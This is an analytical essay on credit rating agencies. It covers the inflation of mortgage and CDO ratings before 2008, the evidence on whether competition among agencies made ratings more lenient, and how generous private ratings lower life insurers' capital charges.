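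The rating depended on more than the model. The analyst also checked the legal documents and projected cash flows, and often negotiated with the arranger over how particular features would affect each tranche. A committee then voted on the rating. The arranger could accept the result, appeal or go to another agency. It usually paid only for a rating it chose to publish, as in Bolton and colleagues' model.

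Until December 2006, Moody's analysts rated each new subprime pool by comparing it with subprime pools they had already rated, rather than by using the firm's mortgage model. This carried any earlier mistake forward. Neither Moody's nor S&P checked whether the loan data were true. Frank Raiter, who ran S&P's mortgage ratings until 2005, told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that S&P discouraged staff from even using the term "due diligence" because it might expose the firm to liability.

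A collateralised debt obligation (CDO) repeated the process with mortgage securities instead of mortgages. The arranger pooled lower tranches, often rated BBB, from many mortgage securities and created a new AAA tranche on top. The agencies took the existing ratings as given and did not re-examine the underlying mortgages. They made assumptions about how likely the securities were to default together, then ran simulations (100,000 in S&P's case). If the BBB ratings were too generous, the CDO's ratings were based on that error.

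### Why the banks had more leverage than companies

In 1995 a journalist described how company treasurers probably saw rating agencies: "You can't control them, and you can't escape them." A manufacturer that issues a bond every few years is a small customer for an agency, and it cannot rearrange its factories to earn a better rating.

The mortgage arrangers were large customers. SEC staff, who examined the three biggest agencies, reported in July 2008 that 12 arrangers accounted for about 80% of a sample of 642 subprime deals. Eleven arrangers, largely the same banks, accounted for 92% of 368 CDOs. S&P earned over $265 million from rating mortgage securities and related CDOs in 2006. If the 12 subprime arrangers accounted for 80% of that revenue too, each brought S&P nearly $18 million that year on average, compared with the roughly $212,500 it would have earned from rating the manufacturer's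 $500 million bond.

Moody's published many of its models, so an arranger could also test a pool of loans in advance. It could then swap loans or move the boundaries between tranches, and submit a version that only just passed.

Banks sometimes tried to choose the analyst as well. Richard Michalek, a lawyer who rated CDOs at Moody's, testified that his managers had told him Credit Suisse First Boston and Merrill Lynch wanted him replaced on future deals. Yuri Yoshizawa, who ran Moody's derivatives group, acknowledged taking analysts off certain banks' deals but said the purpose was to protect them from abuse. Either way, the bank got a different analyst, and strict analysts could lose work just as strict auditors could.

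### Threats, exceptions and delays

Bankers openly threatened to use other raters. In May 2006 a UBS banker warned an S&P manager that a stricter method would "kill" S&P's residential business and might force UBS to use only Moody's and Fitch. Another S&P manager told a colleague that the new model was more conservative but that S&P had not meant "to do anything to bump us off a significant amount of deals". Gary Witt, a former Moody's manager, told the government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that banks threatened to take their business away "all the time".

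A threat doesn't prove the resulting rating was wrong. In 2004 S&P lost a large Mizuho deal because it wanted a cushion at least 10% bigger than Moody's did, and its staff urged a response before the next deal. Perhaps S&P's cushion was too big, and losing the deal was a useful sign of that. Other emails are harder to excuse. In March 2005 Frank Parisi, a research director at S&P, wrote that the firm could have released a new version of its mortgage model months earlier if it hadn't had to "massage the sub-prime and Alt - A numbers to preserve market share". (Alt-A loans required little or no documentation.) In June he warned that changing criteria to win deals was "putting the entire S&P franchise at risk".

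Small concessions also accumulated, because analysts who were short of time would waive a rule for one deal, insisting that this set no precedent, and the bank would cite the waiver on the next. Michalek complained in 2006 that Credit Suisse was exploiting hurried reviews and a "growing sense of 'precedent'". Moody's CDO group had about seven lawyers for 40 to 60 deals in 1999 and about 12 for over 600 deals in 2006, an increase from roughly seven deals per lawyer to 50.

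Vertical ABS CDO 2007-1, a CDO arranged by UBS, illustrates how a rating could go wrong without an obvious lie. S&P's analysts complained that the banker would not model the cash flows by their rules, and a senior director commented, "Deals likely not to perform." One tranche, meant to be rated BBB, failed the test by one basis point. The next day an analyst found a modelling mistake that had made the test too harsh, and the tranche passed. S&P gave eight of the nine tranches investment-grade ratings in April 2007. By October Moody's had cut all but one of its own ratings to junk, and the CDO went into liquidation in 2008.

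The correction may well have been right. But if analysts look for mistakes mainly when a deal fails, they will find the mistakes that hurt the client and miss those that help it, so their ratings will drift upwards even if every correction is sound.

The Senate's investigators naturally picked out damaging emails, but some of the emails they published are less damaging. When Merrill Lynch agreed to a higher fee for one CDO on the assumption that Moody's would seek "middle ground" on the ratings, Moody's replied that the analysis should be independent of the fee. After the first mass downgrades, Ian Bell, who headed S&P's structured finance ratings in Europe, wrote to colleagues that S&P was the most ethical organisation Bell had ever seen and that its real weakness was arrogance. The emails establish that commercial pressure sometimes changed criteria and ratings, but not how often this happened.

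### The Moody's memorandum and the settlements

In October 2007 Moody's chief executive, Raymond McDaniel, emailed a memorandum titled *Credit Policy issues at Moody's suggested by the subprime/liquidity crisis*. Andy Kimball, the chief credit officer, later told Senate staff that he had written it, though many accounts credit McDaniel. The memorandum begins with Fitch, which had become an acceptable substitute for Moody's or S&P in a growing number of markets, and discusses how agencies compete once clients can do without one of them.

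Kimball thought that agencies should compete mainly on the quality of their ratings, but that quality was their weakest selling point, partly because it takes years to measure. That alone would only have made agencies compete on price and service, as other businesses do. In a passage that Patterson also quotes, Kimball described a more serious problem, which was that some markets penalised quality "by awarding rating mandates based on the lowest credit enhancement", meaning that the work went to the agency that required the smallest cushion against losses. He added that even investors, who might have been expected to want accuracy, disliked downgrades of securities they already owned.

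Kimball also acknowledged in the memorandum that, as head of corporate ratings, he had given managers targets for both market share and rating quality, offered few suggestions for reconciling the two, and assumed they would find a balance. Moody's assigned ratings by committee to protect them from individual bias, but Kimball noted that market-share targets could influence whole committees and departments. He proposed that nobody with such a target should chair a rating committee, but conceded that this would not solve the problem.

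It also offers an explanation that has little to do with competition. Kimball described the mortgage teams as conscientious people who badly wanted to get the ratings right. But Moody's had rated these securities successfully for 24 years, helped by rising house prices and low interest rates, and its managers had probably mistaken some of that luck for skill.

Both agencies later settled with the US Justice Department and several states. S&P paid $1.375 billion in 2015 and signed a statement of facts acknowledging that it had decided when to test and release model updates based partly on how they would affect its business with issuers. Moody's paid almost $864 million in 2017 and acknowledged that it had applied a more lenient standard to some securities than the one it had published, without telling the public. Neither admitted breaking the law. Companies settle for many reasons, but S&P's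 admission closely fits Parisi's email from ten years earlier.

### Tests on hundreds of CDOs

Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, examined 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007 and compared the size of their AAA tranches with what a leading rating agency's main model would have allowed. The agency often adjusted the model's results upward, allowing larger AAA tranches. The largest increases went to the CDOs for which the model allowed the least AAA, and the obvious legitimate reasons for an adjustment explained little of this pattern. CDOs with larger adjustments later suffered worse downgrades, and the model's unadjusted results were more accurate than the agency's ratings. Before April 2007, 91.2% of the AAA-rated CDOs met only the agency's default-rate standard for AA, one grade lower.

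This is strong evidence that discretion made the ratings worse. It is weaker evidence about competition, since an agency without rivals might also adjust its model's results to collect fees on more deals.

Griffin and Tang (2011), in *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?*, test the financial motive more directly by comparing two departments of one agency. The ratings department brought in new deals, while the surveillance department monitored old ones. The ratings department made more favourable assumptions about the same CDOs, and changes in the assets, the time between the two reports and the market's collapse in 2007 did not explain the difference. CDOs that received more favourable assumptions from the ratings department were more likely to be downgraded later. If the ratings department had followed the surveillance department's procedures, 19.7% of the CDOs would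 have had at least one AAA tranche that failed the key criteria.

Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013) tested whether arrangers were shopping among honest agencies for the best rating or agencies were catering to arrangers by relaxing their standards. According to Huang and Li's *The Credit Rating Game*, the study found that CDOs rated by both Moody's and S&P were more likely to default than those rated by only one. If arrangers were shopping, a tranche rated AAA by both agencies should have been safer than one with a single rating, because the arranger of the latter may have dropped the other agency for being too strict. The study also found signs that each agency took its rival's actions into account, as an agency would if it relaxed its standard to keep up.

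The result is evidence against shopping as the whole explanation, but doesn't rule it out. Among CDOs backed by asset-backed securities, tranches with a single rating were more likely to have been downgraded by January 2008, especially if the rating came from S&P, as we would expect if arrangers shopped for ratings. Early downgrades and eventual defaults measure different things, and the deals for which arrangers sought two ratings may have differed from those for which they sought one.

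Moody's market share makes catering the likelier explanation, at least for CDOs. An internal email from October 2007 put its share at 94% of deals, down from over 98% in earlier quarters, and asked whether this was a reason for concern. If Moody's rated nearly every deal, arrangers cannot often have dropped it for being too strict. Either it rarely disagreed with its rivals or it usually gave way when it did. If it gave way because it feared losing deals, its market share need not have fallen.

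Huang and Li try to measure how much the agencies influenced each other. In their model, each agency chooses between a lenient and a strict rating for each CDO, based partly on what it expects its rival to do. They estimate that competition raised the probability of a lenient rating by 31% for Moody's and 27% for S&P, with larger effects for complex CDOs and those with powerful underwriters. These figures depend heavily on the model. If both agencies rated the same CDOs leniently because they made the same mistake, the estimated effect of competition could include some of that shared error.

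### Mistakes about houses and correlation

The agencies had almost no data on how subprime loans would behave when house prices fell, because most of their subprime records came from the boom that began in the mid-1990s. A former Moody's manager compared relying on these records to studying a century of Antarctic weather to forecast Hawaii's. S&P bought data on about 640,000 loans in 2002, but the equation it derived predicted fewer defaults on adjustable-rate loans than on fixed-rate ones. S&P found this implausible and left the result out of its model.

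CDO ratings depended even more on correlation, the tendency of securities to default together. Richard Gugliada, who had run S&P's CDO group, told Senate investigators that S&P had set the correlation for mortgage securities at 40 out of 100, and that the crisis showed it should have been closer to 80 or 90.

A simplified calculation gives a sense of how much this matters. Take a large pool of similar securities exposed to one common risk, such as national house prices, and suppose that the AAA tranche loses money only if more than half of them default. In the standard bell-curve model, the chance of that is

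Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ),

where p is each security's own chance of default, ρ is the correlation, and Φ(x) is the chance that a standard bell-curve variable falls below x.

| Each security's chance of default | Chance of AAA losses if ρ = 0.4 | Chance of AAA losses if ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5% | 3.3% |
| 20% | 9.2% | 17.3% |

Doubling the correlation makes losses about seven times as likely. Raising each security's chance of default from 5% to 20% has a larger effect, making losses about 20 times as likely even at the lower correlation. An agency could underestimate both the correlation and the default risk without any pressure from a client.

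The pattern of downgrades also points to a shared misjudgement about housing. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published the share of AAA securities that had fallen below investment grade by February 2010, by loan type and year of issue. Prime fixed-rate loans, which went to borrowers with good credit, were the safest type.

| Year of issue | Subprime | Prime fixed-rate |
|---|---|---|
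| 2004 | 11% | 3% |
| 2005 | 53% | 39% |
| 2006 | 93% | 81% |
| 2007 | 91% | 92% |

Pressure from arrangers was also intense in 2004, when S&P lost the Mizuho deal, yet most AAA securities from that year kept an investment-grade rating. Borrowers from 2004 had two years of rising prices behind them when the market peaked in 2006, so many could refinance or sell, while borrowers from 2007 could not. Lending standards also got worse over the period. The table overstates how much money AAA investors lost, because a downgrade to junk is not itself a loss.

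The effects of competition are hard to separate completely from honest error, because commercial priorities influenced how hard the agencies looked for their mistakes. Moody's generally bought no new loan data for its mortgage model between 2002 and 2006. Witt, who managed its CDO modelling, had to work nights and weekends on improving how it treated correlation, because deals filled the working week. Moody's adopted only part of the resulting proposal.

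The agencies also did little to warn investors once they knew more. In 2006 S&P raised the cushion it required for subprime securities by 40%, so a pool that had needed a 20% cushion would now need 28%. Moody's raised its cushion by about 30%. Both agencies applied the stricter standards to new deals but not to existing ones. They told Senate investigators that loan performance was a better guide for old deals than a revised model. But several S&P managers and analysts said the real reasons were a shortage of staff and fear of disrupting the market.

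### Capital rules and Moody's stock-market listing

Capital rules based on ratings especially favored AAA mortgage securities. Under standards that took effect in 2002, American banks needed about $4 of capital for every $100 of ordinary home mortgages but only $1.60 for AAA securities backed by the same mortgages. This helps explain why demand was strong and why buyers asked few questions. It doesn't explain why a rating agency would require too small a cushion against losses for an AAA rating, unless the agency was also trying to please its clients.

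Some former employees blame a change at Moody's around 2000, the year it became an independent listed company. They recalled that the firm had been academic and conservative but began to focus on market share as Brian Clarkson rose to run structured finance and later became president. Michalek testified that after the banks told Clarkson which analysts were difficult, Clarkson asked to be convinced "why he shouldn't fire me". In 2006, McDaniel earned more than $8 million and Clarkson earned $3.8 million.

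But S&P remained a division of McGraw-Hill, a publisher that was already listed, and it made much the same mistakes. Going public may have made Moody's more eager for quick profits, but it cannot be the main cause of a failure both firms shared.

### How much competition can explain

Nobody has measured precisely how much each cause contributed to the failure. For CDOs, the best rough guide is the comparison between departments. In about a fifth of CDOs, at least one tranche was rated AAA only because the ratings department used more lenient assumptions than the surveillance department. The rest would have passed under either department's assumptions. This comparison could understate the effect of competition, because both departments relied on an agency whose standards commercial pressure had already influenced, or overstate it, because a monopolist's ratings department would want fees too.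 Competition for clients probably explains a substantial minority of the inflated CDO ratings, and it may have made many others somewhat worse.

Competition for clients explains less of the collapse in mortgage securities themselves. If the main problem had been that agencies delayed stricter standards for commercial reasons, the securities issued after they tightened those standards in 2006 should have held up. Some banks got exemptions for deals already under way, and the loans were getting worse, but a 91% failure rate among subprime AAA securities from 2007 suggests that even the improved models badly underestimated the risk. Even an honest agency with no rivals would probably have given AAA ratings to many securities that later failed.

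Less competition would not necessarily have produced better models either. Raiter said that S&P's management saw no point in paying for improvements, because S&P already rated 92% or more of mortgage securities and a better model would not add to its revenue.

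## What happened to ratings when new agencies entered

The corporate bond market allows a clear comparison of ratings before and after competition increased. Moody's and S&P dominated it until the late 1990s, and Fitch grew into a serious third agency over the next decade. The mortgage securities market doesn't allow such a clear comparison, because Fitch was already a substantial rival there before the boom.

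### A third rating that could only help

Fitch is nearly as old as Moody's, but it stayed small until new managers recapitalised it in 1989. It merged with IBCA, a British agency, in 1997 and bought two more competitors in 2000. In the median industry, Fitch issued less than a tenth of bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007, according to Becker and Milbourn's *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (2011).

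Borrowers had a good reason to add a Fitch rating. Until July 2005, the bond index run by Lehman Brothers classified a bond by the lower of its Moody's and S&P ratings. After that, it used the middle of the Moody's, S&P and Fitch ratings. If S&P rated a bond BBB- and Moody's rated it one notch lower, the bond was junk under the old rule. Under the new rule, a Fitch rating of BBB- or better made it investment grade, while a lower one left it junk and the borrower lost only the fee. *Do Credit Rating Agencies Inflate Their Ratings?* (Bae, Driss and Roberts, 2017) describes a study by Bongaerts, Cremers and Goetzmann, which found that a Fitch rating lowered a bond's yield only when it made the bond investment grade in this way. The yield then fell by about 0.4 percentage points, saving the borrower about $2 million a year on a $500 million bond.

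Fitch grew much faster in some industries than in others, and Becker and Milbourn's study depends on this unevenness.

| Industry | Fitch's share of ratings, 1995–2000 | 2001–2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Real estate | 17% | 42% |
| Construction | 8% | 28% |
| Finance and insurance | 30% | 36% |
| Air, water and road transport, and pipelines | 12% | 15% |

The test is whether Moody's and S&P changed their own ratings more in the industries where Fitch gained more market share. Fitch's ratings are not counted. Both older agencies rate practically every corporate bond sold publicly in the United States, whether or not the borrower pays, so a borrower could not suppress a harsh rating by refusing to pay for it. That largely rules out ratings shopping as an explanation. If the two agencies' ratings rose, either the companies had become safer or the agencies had become more lenient.

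### Ratings, yields and defaults

In its simplest useful form, the comparison is

rating = β × Fitch's share + industry effect + year effect + error,

where Fitch's share is its share of all bond ratings in that industry and year. The industry effect removes permanent differences, such as real estate companies always having weaker credit than utilities. The year effect removes anything that moved all ratings at once, such as a recession. What is left is whether ratings in real estate, say, rose relative to ratings in transport as Fitch expanded in the one and barely grew in the other.

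Becker and Milbourn estimate that ratings rose by about 0.13 notches for every 10 percentage points that Fitch's share grew. Fitch's share grew by 22 percentage points more in real estate than in transport, which implies that competition lifted real estate ratings by about 0.3 notches relative to transport. An increase of one standard deviation in Fitch's share, or 14 percentage points, raised company ratings by 0.19 notches, equivalent to one company in five moving up a notch. When they compared each company only with itself over time and added 18 controls for its size, profits and debts, the effect shrank to one company in nine and was significant only at the 10% level. For individual bonds, the effect was equivalent to one bond in 17 moving up a notch.

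Competition raised ratings more for companies with heavy debts, which gain more from a better rating. The same increase in competition raised a company's rating by about 0.17 notches more if its ratio of debt to assets was 20 percentage points higher.

A general rise in ratings would do little harm to investors who knew about it and adjusted. So Becker and Milbourn also tested whether ratings still separated good borrowers from bad ones, first using yields from about 110,000 bond trades by insurance companies. Better ratings normally go with lower yields. This link was about a third weaker when Fitch had 31% of an industry's ratings (the 75th percentile in their data) than when it had 13% (the 25th percentile).

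But the gap in yields between strong and weak borrowers also narrows when credit is easy, as it was in the mid-2000s, when Fitch's share was highest. The regressions account for monthly changes in the average yield, but not for changes in the yield gap between high and low ratings. Some of the weaker link between ratings and yields may therefore come from the credit boom.

The most direct test is default. With Fitch's share at 13%, companies that S&P rated speculative grade were 7.7 times as likely as investment-grade companies to be in default three years later. With Fitch's share at 31%, they were only 2.2 times as likely. These are striking numbers, and they appear in most accounts of the study, but they are less damning than they look. The estimates behind them imply roughly these default rates:

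| Fitch's share | Speculative grade | Investment grade |
|---|---|---|
| 13% | 2.4% | 0.3% |
| 31% | 1.0% | 0.5% |

Most of the change comes from speculative-grade companies defaulting less, which inflated ratings would not cause. If S&P promoted its safest speculative-grade companies to investment grade, the ones left behind would be riskier on average, and default rates should rise in both groups. A healthier economy is a better explanation for the fall, and this particular comparison doesn't control for the year.

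When Becker and Milbourn controlled for year, industry and company accounts, the link between ratings and default still weakened by almost two-thirds as Fitch's share rose from 13% to 31%. When they also let the link differ by year and by industry, the estimated weakening was about half as large and significant only at the 10% level. The sample had fewer than 200 defaults, so none of these estimates can be very precise.

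The third test in Becker and Milbourn's 2009 draft used share prices. They fell further after a downgrade in industries where Fitch was stronger, which suggests that the older agencies were waiting until a company was in worse shape before cutting its rating.

### The argument over where Fitch grew

Fitch's market share was not randomly assigned across industries. If Fitch expanded where companies were getting safer anyway, ratings would have risen along with its share even if Moody's and S&P had not reacted to the competition.

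Becker and Milbourn tested the most obvious forms of this explanation and found that Fitch's share was not related to how much an industry borrowed, how many ratings it needed or how profitable it was. Company accounts also predicted default about as well in industries where Fitch had a large share as in others, so Fitch did not do better where default was hard to predict. Within an industry, the bonds that Fitch rated tended to have lower ratings from Moody's and S&P, presumably because disappointed borrowers wanted another opinion. That would tend to hide an upward effect of competition on ratings.

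They also used an instrument, meaning a stand-in for Fitch's actual share that later events could not have influenced. For each industry, they drew a straight line from Fitch's share in 1995, here called s, to 35.5%, its median share in 2006:

predicted share after t years = s + t × (35.5% − s) / 11.

Fitch's share should grow by about 2.8 percentage points a year in an industry where it began at 5%, but by only 0.5 where it began at 30%. Using these predictions in place of the real shares, they again found that competition raised ratings, and by several times as much as before. But they advise against reading much into the size of the effect because the estimates varied so widely.

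The instrument removes the worry that Fitch expanded in response to good news after 1995, but industries where Fitch started small may still have been on a different path for other reasons. For example, Fitch began with a high share in finance. If something unrelated to Fitch held down ratings in finance over the next decade, the instrument would make the higher ratings in other industries look like an effect of competition.

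Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, re-examined Fitch's expansion and found no relation between its market share and ratings after controlling for unobservable industry effects. They concluded that competition did not inflate ratings. Vu, Alsakka and ap Gwilym (2021), in *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality?*, note that the relation disappeared after Bae, Kang and Wang had also removed regulated companies from the sample.

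Becker and Milbourn controlled for permanent differences between industries, so the remaining risk is a misleading correlation caused by changes within an industry. For example, if retailers signed safer leases that their accounts didn't reveal, and Fitch hired more retail analysts in the same years, ratings and Fitch's share would rise together although neither caused the other.

The sample contains 19,630 company ratings, but it provides less evidence than its size suggests because Fitch's share varies only by industry and year. When Becker and Milbourn average their data by industry and year, they have 160 observations, and a few industries with unusual histories could strongly affect the results. With so little variation, adding more controls can also easily make a real effect disappear. Removing regulated companies is a reasonable check, but it discards some of the most relevant cases,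 since finance and utilities were among the industries where Fitch was most established.

The result for indebted companies is the hardest for the critics to explain. Becker and Milbourn compared companies in the same industry and year, so the result can't come from anything that raised the whole industry's ratings equally. A hidden cause would have to help indebted companies in particular. Cheaper credit might do that, so the result isn't conclusive, but it makes a small upward effect on ratings somewhat more likely than none. Bae, Kang and Wang's finding also concerns the level of ratings, and leaves open whether ratings became less informative.

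Kee-Hong Bae, one of the critics, later found an effect in Canada. With Driss and Roberts, he studied the ratings of DBRS, a Canadian agency, from 2004 to 2012, when it faced competition at home from the three big American agencies. They report that DBRS rated Canadian bonds more favorably when this competition was stronger, especially those of companies that relied heavily on debt. Investors also paid less attention to DBRS's ratings than to the American agencies'. Bae and his coauthors suggest that a small agency under pressure from larger ones would lose more now from a client leaving than it would later from a damaged reputation.

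### Stricter ratings are not always better ones

If rivals make agencies more lenient, agencies with few rivals should be stricter. Hung, Kraft and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Market Power and Credit Rating Standards*, using S&P's ratings of non-financial companies in 27 developed markets from 1994 to 2016. With the same finances and economic conditions, an American company would have been rated 2.6 notches lower in 2016 than in 1994, and a non-American company 4.3 notches lower. Ratings fell after S&P's share of a region's market rose.

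Two things that both trend over time will look related whether or not they are, so a sudden change is more informative. In 2007 the SEC made the Japan Credit Rating Agency an NRSRO under the previous year's reform of American registration, for reasons unrelated to how S&P was rating Japanese companies. The global agencies' share of the Japanese market then fell, and their ratings of Japanese companies became more generous relative to those of companies elsewhere in Asia and the Pacific. The financial crisis complicates the comparison because it began soon afterwards and may have affected Japan differently from its neighbours. Even so, the result is consistent with Becker and Milbourn's.

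It is less clear that investors were worse off. Defaults fell in the United States as ratings got tougher and did not change significantly elsewhere, so the companies had not become riskier. Hung and colleagues argue that investors punish an agency for ratings that turn out too high but hardly ever for ratings that turn out too low. A dominant agency with a lot to protect may therefore be too harsh. This harshness had a drawback, because companies whose ratings were lower than their finances predicted went on to borrow less. In a later summary of the work, *How Rating Agencies’ Market Power Affects Credit Rating Standards* (2022), Hung, Kraft and colleagues caution that dominance may also produce more false warnings and discourage innovation.

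This weakens any argument that treats higher ratings as worse ratings, because some of the leniency that competition brings could be correcting ratings that were too low. The tests on yields and defaults therefore matter more, but they also have greater statistical problems.

### An entrant that sold a tougher grade

Insurance companies need ratings too, because customers want to know that an insurer will still be able to pay claims years from now. A.M. Best once had this market to itself. Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips (2012) found that when S&P entered, it set a higher standard than A.M. Best did for a similar grade. Bae, Driss and Roberts add that the insurers that chose to get a second rating from S&P were better than average for their A.M. Best grade.

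A safe insurer has reason to pay for a rating from a stricter agency, because a good grade separates it from riskier insurers. Suppose 100 insurers all hold an A from A.M. Best, and their chances of failure are spread evenly between 0.5% and 1.5%. Customers who see only that A assume each insurer has a 1% risk. S&P then offers its own A, but only to insurers with a risk below 1%. An insurer with both grades has shown that it belongs to the safer half, where the average risk is 0.75%. Customers who notice that an insurer has no A from S&P can put its risk at 1.25%.

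S&P thus made money by being strict, even though the insurers paid. This strategy works only if customers care about the difference between a safe insurer and a very safe one, and understand that the two agencies' grades don't mean the same thing. It would have failed with buyers who only needed an A from any agency to satisfy a rule. Becker and Milbourn point out that the finding depends on a particular model of what each insurer's rating should have been. It also concerns a move from one agency to two, whereas Fitch joined two existing agencies, and a second opinion probably adds more information than a third.

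### Governments as clients

A government is an especially useful client for a rating agency, since agencies do not normally rate a country's companies until they have rated its government. Between 2000 and 2018, S&P rated 24 governments for the first time and then gave first ratings to 141 banks and companies in those countries. An agency that offends a finance ministry may therefore lose fees from the country's banks and companies as well as from the government.

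Vu and colleagues examined the ratings of 132 governments from 2000 to 2016 and found that the growth of two agencies had opposite effects. After Fitch's market share in a region rose by one standard deviation, Moody's ratings were 1.6 notches higher on average and S&P's were one notch higher. The pattern was stronger where governments had asked and paid for their ratings, as expected if the agencies were catering to clients.

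DBRS, which became a serious competitor in this market around 2005, was about 0.3 notches more lenient than the others. Yet when its share rose, the three larger agencies became stricter, and S&P did so whether or not the governments paid it. Vu and colleagues think the big agencies matched Fitch because they saw it as a threat to their business, but saw DBRS as a newcomer whose credibility they could undermine by looking tougher.

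That is possible, but the dates suggest another explanation. Much of DBRS's growth overlapped with the European debt crisis, when the larger agencies were cutting their ratings of several governments. For a time, DBRS was the only one of the four to keep Portugal at investment grade, which allowed the European Central Bank to keep accepting Portuguese bonds as collateral. A government facing downgrades from three agencies has good reason to welcome a fourth, so the larger agencies' strictness may have helped DBRS grow, rather than DBRS's growth making them stricter.

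The estimates for Fitch are also suspiciously large. An effect of 1.6 notches is about eight times what Becker and Milbourn found for companies, and Fitch's share of a region's government ratings probably reflects many things besides competitive pressure, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size. Vu and colleagues also found that the link between competition and ratings weakened after the United States and Europe tightened regulation of the agencies from 2010.

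### Commercial mortgages after 2008

After the crisis, investors in structured finance had good reason to distrust ratings, and the big agencies had reputations to repair. If those pressures were enough to make competition healthy, it should have been healthy in this market.

Issuers continued to shop around for ratings. In 2010 Redwood Trust, a property investment firm, approached both S&P and Moody's about a new mortgage bond. S&P had reservations, and Redwood chose Moody's and sold more than $200 million of bonds with Moody's top rating. Two years later, Fitch's chief executive said that Credit Suisse had dropped Fitch from a mortgage deal because Fitch took a harsher view than the two agencies that rated the deal AAA.

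New agencies also moved into securities backed by loans on offices, shops and hotels. Flynn and Ghent studied their arrival in *Competition and Credit Ratings After the Fall* (2018). According to Vu and colleagues' summary, the study found that DBRS, the newcomer, and the three larger agencies all relaxed their standards to attract business. Cohen and Manuszak (2013) had earlier found that Moody's and S&P inflated their structured finance ratings in response to Fitch, most when Fitch was new and small, and less over time. So an entrant may do the most damage at the start, when each side is still learning how much the other will relax its standards.

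In January 2015, S&P settled an SEC case over its ratings of commercial mortgage securities, separate from the Justice Department's case over its pre-crisis ratings. The SEC said that in 2011 S&P had publicly described one test of whether a property's income would cover its loan payments, but used a more lenient one to rate several deals. Investors noticed, S&P withdrew its ratings from a large deal that was about to close, and banks stopped hiring it to rate the main type of commercial mortgage security. S&P rewrote its criteria in 2012 to win back that business and, according to the SEC, promoted them with misleading research. In the settlement, S&P agreed not to rate new deals of that type for a year.

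Baghai and Becker studied S&P's behavior after it lost this business. They found that S&P rated commercial mortgage securities more generously than its competitors did and won back market share. At first, S&P had lost clients within months because investors distrusted it. But an agency that has already lost its reputation in a market has less reputation-based profit there to protect, and a generous rating is the easiest thing it can offer former clients.

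### Where competition made judgements more accurate

Stock analysts at brokerage firms are often too optimistic when they forecast companies' earnings. Hong and Kacperczyk (2010) found that competition between analysts reduced this bias. They studied mergers between brokers, which reduce the number of analysts following a company for reasons usually unrelated to the company.

Becker and Milbourn point to two differences between analysts and rating agencies. Investors who use analysts' research pay for it indirectly, whereas borrowers pay for ratings. And an analyst's forecast usually covers less than a year, so errors soon become clear, while a bad rating can go unnoticed for years. In their 2009 draft, they add that analysts have personal reputations, whereas ratings are issued in a firm's name. A fourth difference is that a company has no formal say in which brokers write about it, so it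 can be unfriendly to a critical analyst but can't replace that analyst with a more favorable one.

All of these differences point in the same direction, so we can't tell from the comparison with analysts which of them matters most. Egan-Jones, another new competitor to S&P, helps to separate them because it at first charged investors, not borrowers. Xia (2014) studied how S&P's ratings of a company changed after Egan-Jones began to rate it. According to Bae, Driss and Roberts, S&P's ratings became lower and followed market measures of risk more closely, and prices reacted more to S&P's rating changes.

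| Added competition | Who paid the added competitor | When errors show | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitch in corporate bonds | Borrowers | After years | Incumbents probably a little more lenient |
| Egan-Jones in corporate bonds | Investors | After years | S&P stricter and more responsive |
| S&P in insurer ratings | Insurers | After years | A tougher grade and more information |
| More stock analysts | Investors, indirectly | Within a year | Less optimistic forecasts |

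Fitch and Egan-Jones both competed with S&P in rating the same kind of bond, and in both cases errors took years to show. Yet S&P seems to have responded to them in opposite ways, so slow feedback alone is an unlikely explanation. The two also differed in who paid them. Borrowers paid Fitch, but they could not hire Egan-Jones to get a better grade. S&P therefore had no reason to compete with Egan-Jones by being generous, but it would look bad if Egan-Jones caught problems first.

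S&P might have lowered its ratings even without Egan-Jones's coverage. Investors want a second opinion most when they think a company is in trouble, so Egan-Jones may have started covering companies whose credit was about to get worse. Egan-Jones was also tiny, and the same result might not hold for a large agency paid by investors.

The insurance case shows that being paid by the company it judges does not always make a rater lenient. S&P's strictness attracted insurers because their customers valued it. With corporate bonds, a borrower near the investment-grade cutoff gained more from a lenient third opinion, because that opinion would count in full under an index or capital rule.

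Theory and experiment are consistent with both outcomes. Rabanal and Rud (2018) built a laboratory game from the main features of Bolton and colleagues' model. According to Vu and colleagues, they found that competition gave agencies less incentive to inflate ratings. Agencies with a rival could not charge as much for a good rating, and fewer buyers took ratings at face value. However, a laboratory buyer who is fooled finds out in the next round, and the game has no regulator that accepts ratings even when they are inflated.

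## Private ratings bought for life insurers

An inflated rating usually does harm because some investor believes it, but a life insurer may want a generous rating even on a bond that its own analysts think is riskier than the rating implies. American regulators use the rating to set how much capital the insurer must hold, so the borrower, the insurer and the rating agency can all gain from a generous one. The outsiders are the insurer's policyholders, who may wait decades for their money, and the state guaranty associations, which pay claims up to a limit when an insurer fails and charge the cost to the surviving insurers.

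### What a notch is worth to an insurer

An insurer's capital is what it owns beyond what it expects to owe, and it absorbs losses. Each bond an insurer holds raises the minimum capital it must have by a percentage of the bond's value, and that percentage depends on the bond's rating. Regulators used six percentages until 2021, when they moved to 20. *Giving Life to Private (Rated) Credit* (Gschossmann, Li and colleagues, 2026) and *Market Knows Best* (Drexler and Polacek, 2026) study the effects of this reform.

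| Rating | Old capital charge | Charge since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| AAA | 0.39% | 0.16% |
| A- | 0.39% | 1.02% |
| BBB | 1.26% | about 1.5% |
| BB+ | 4.46% | 3.15% |
| BB- | 4.46% | 6.02% |

Suppose an insurer lends the manufacturer $100 million by buying its bond, and an honest grade would be BB+. The insurer would need $3.15 million of capital. If an agency instead issues a private letter rating of BBB, two notches higher, the insurer needs only about $1.5 million. At a 10% annual cost of capital, this saves the insurer about $165,000 a year, or more if it holds several times the minimum capital. The bond still pays the interest of a BB+ bond. The manufacturer gains too, because the insurer can afford to accept a slightly lower interest rate.

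Under the old rules, a rating one notch more generous reduced the capital an insurer had to hold only if it moved the bond across one of the five boundaries between broad rating bands. Now almost every extra notch reduces it. The reform was meant to stop insurers from buying the riskiest bonds within each band, but it also made lenient raters more useful to them.

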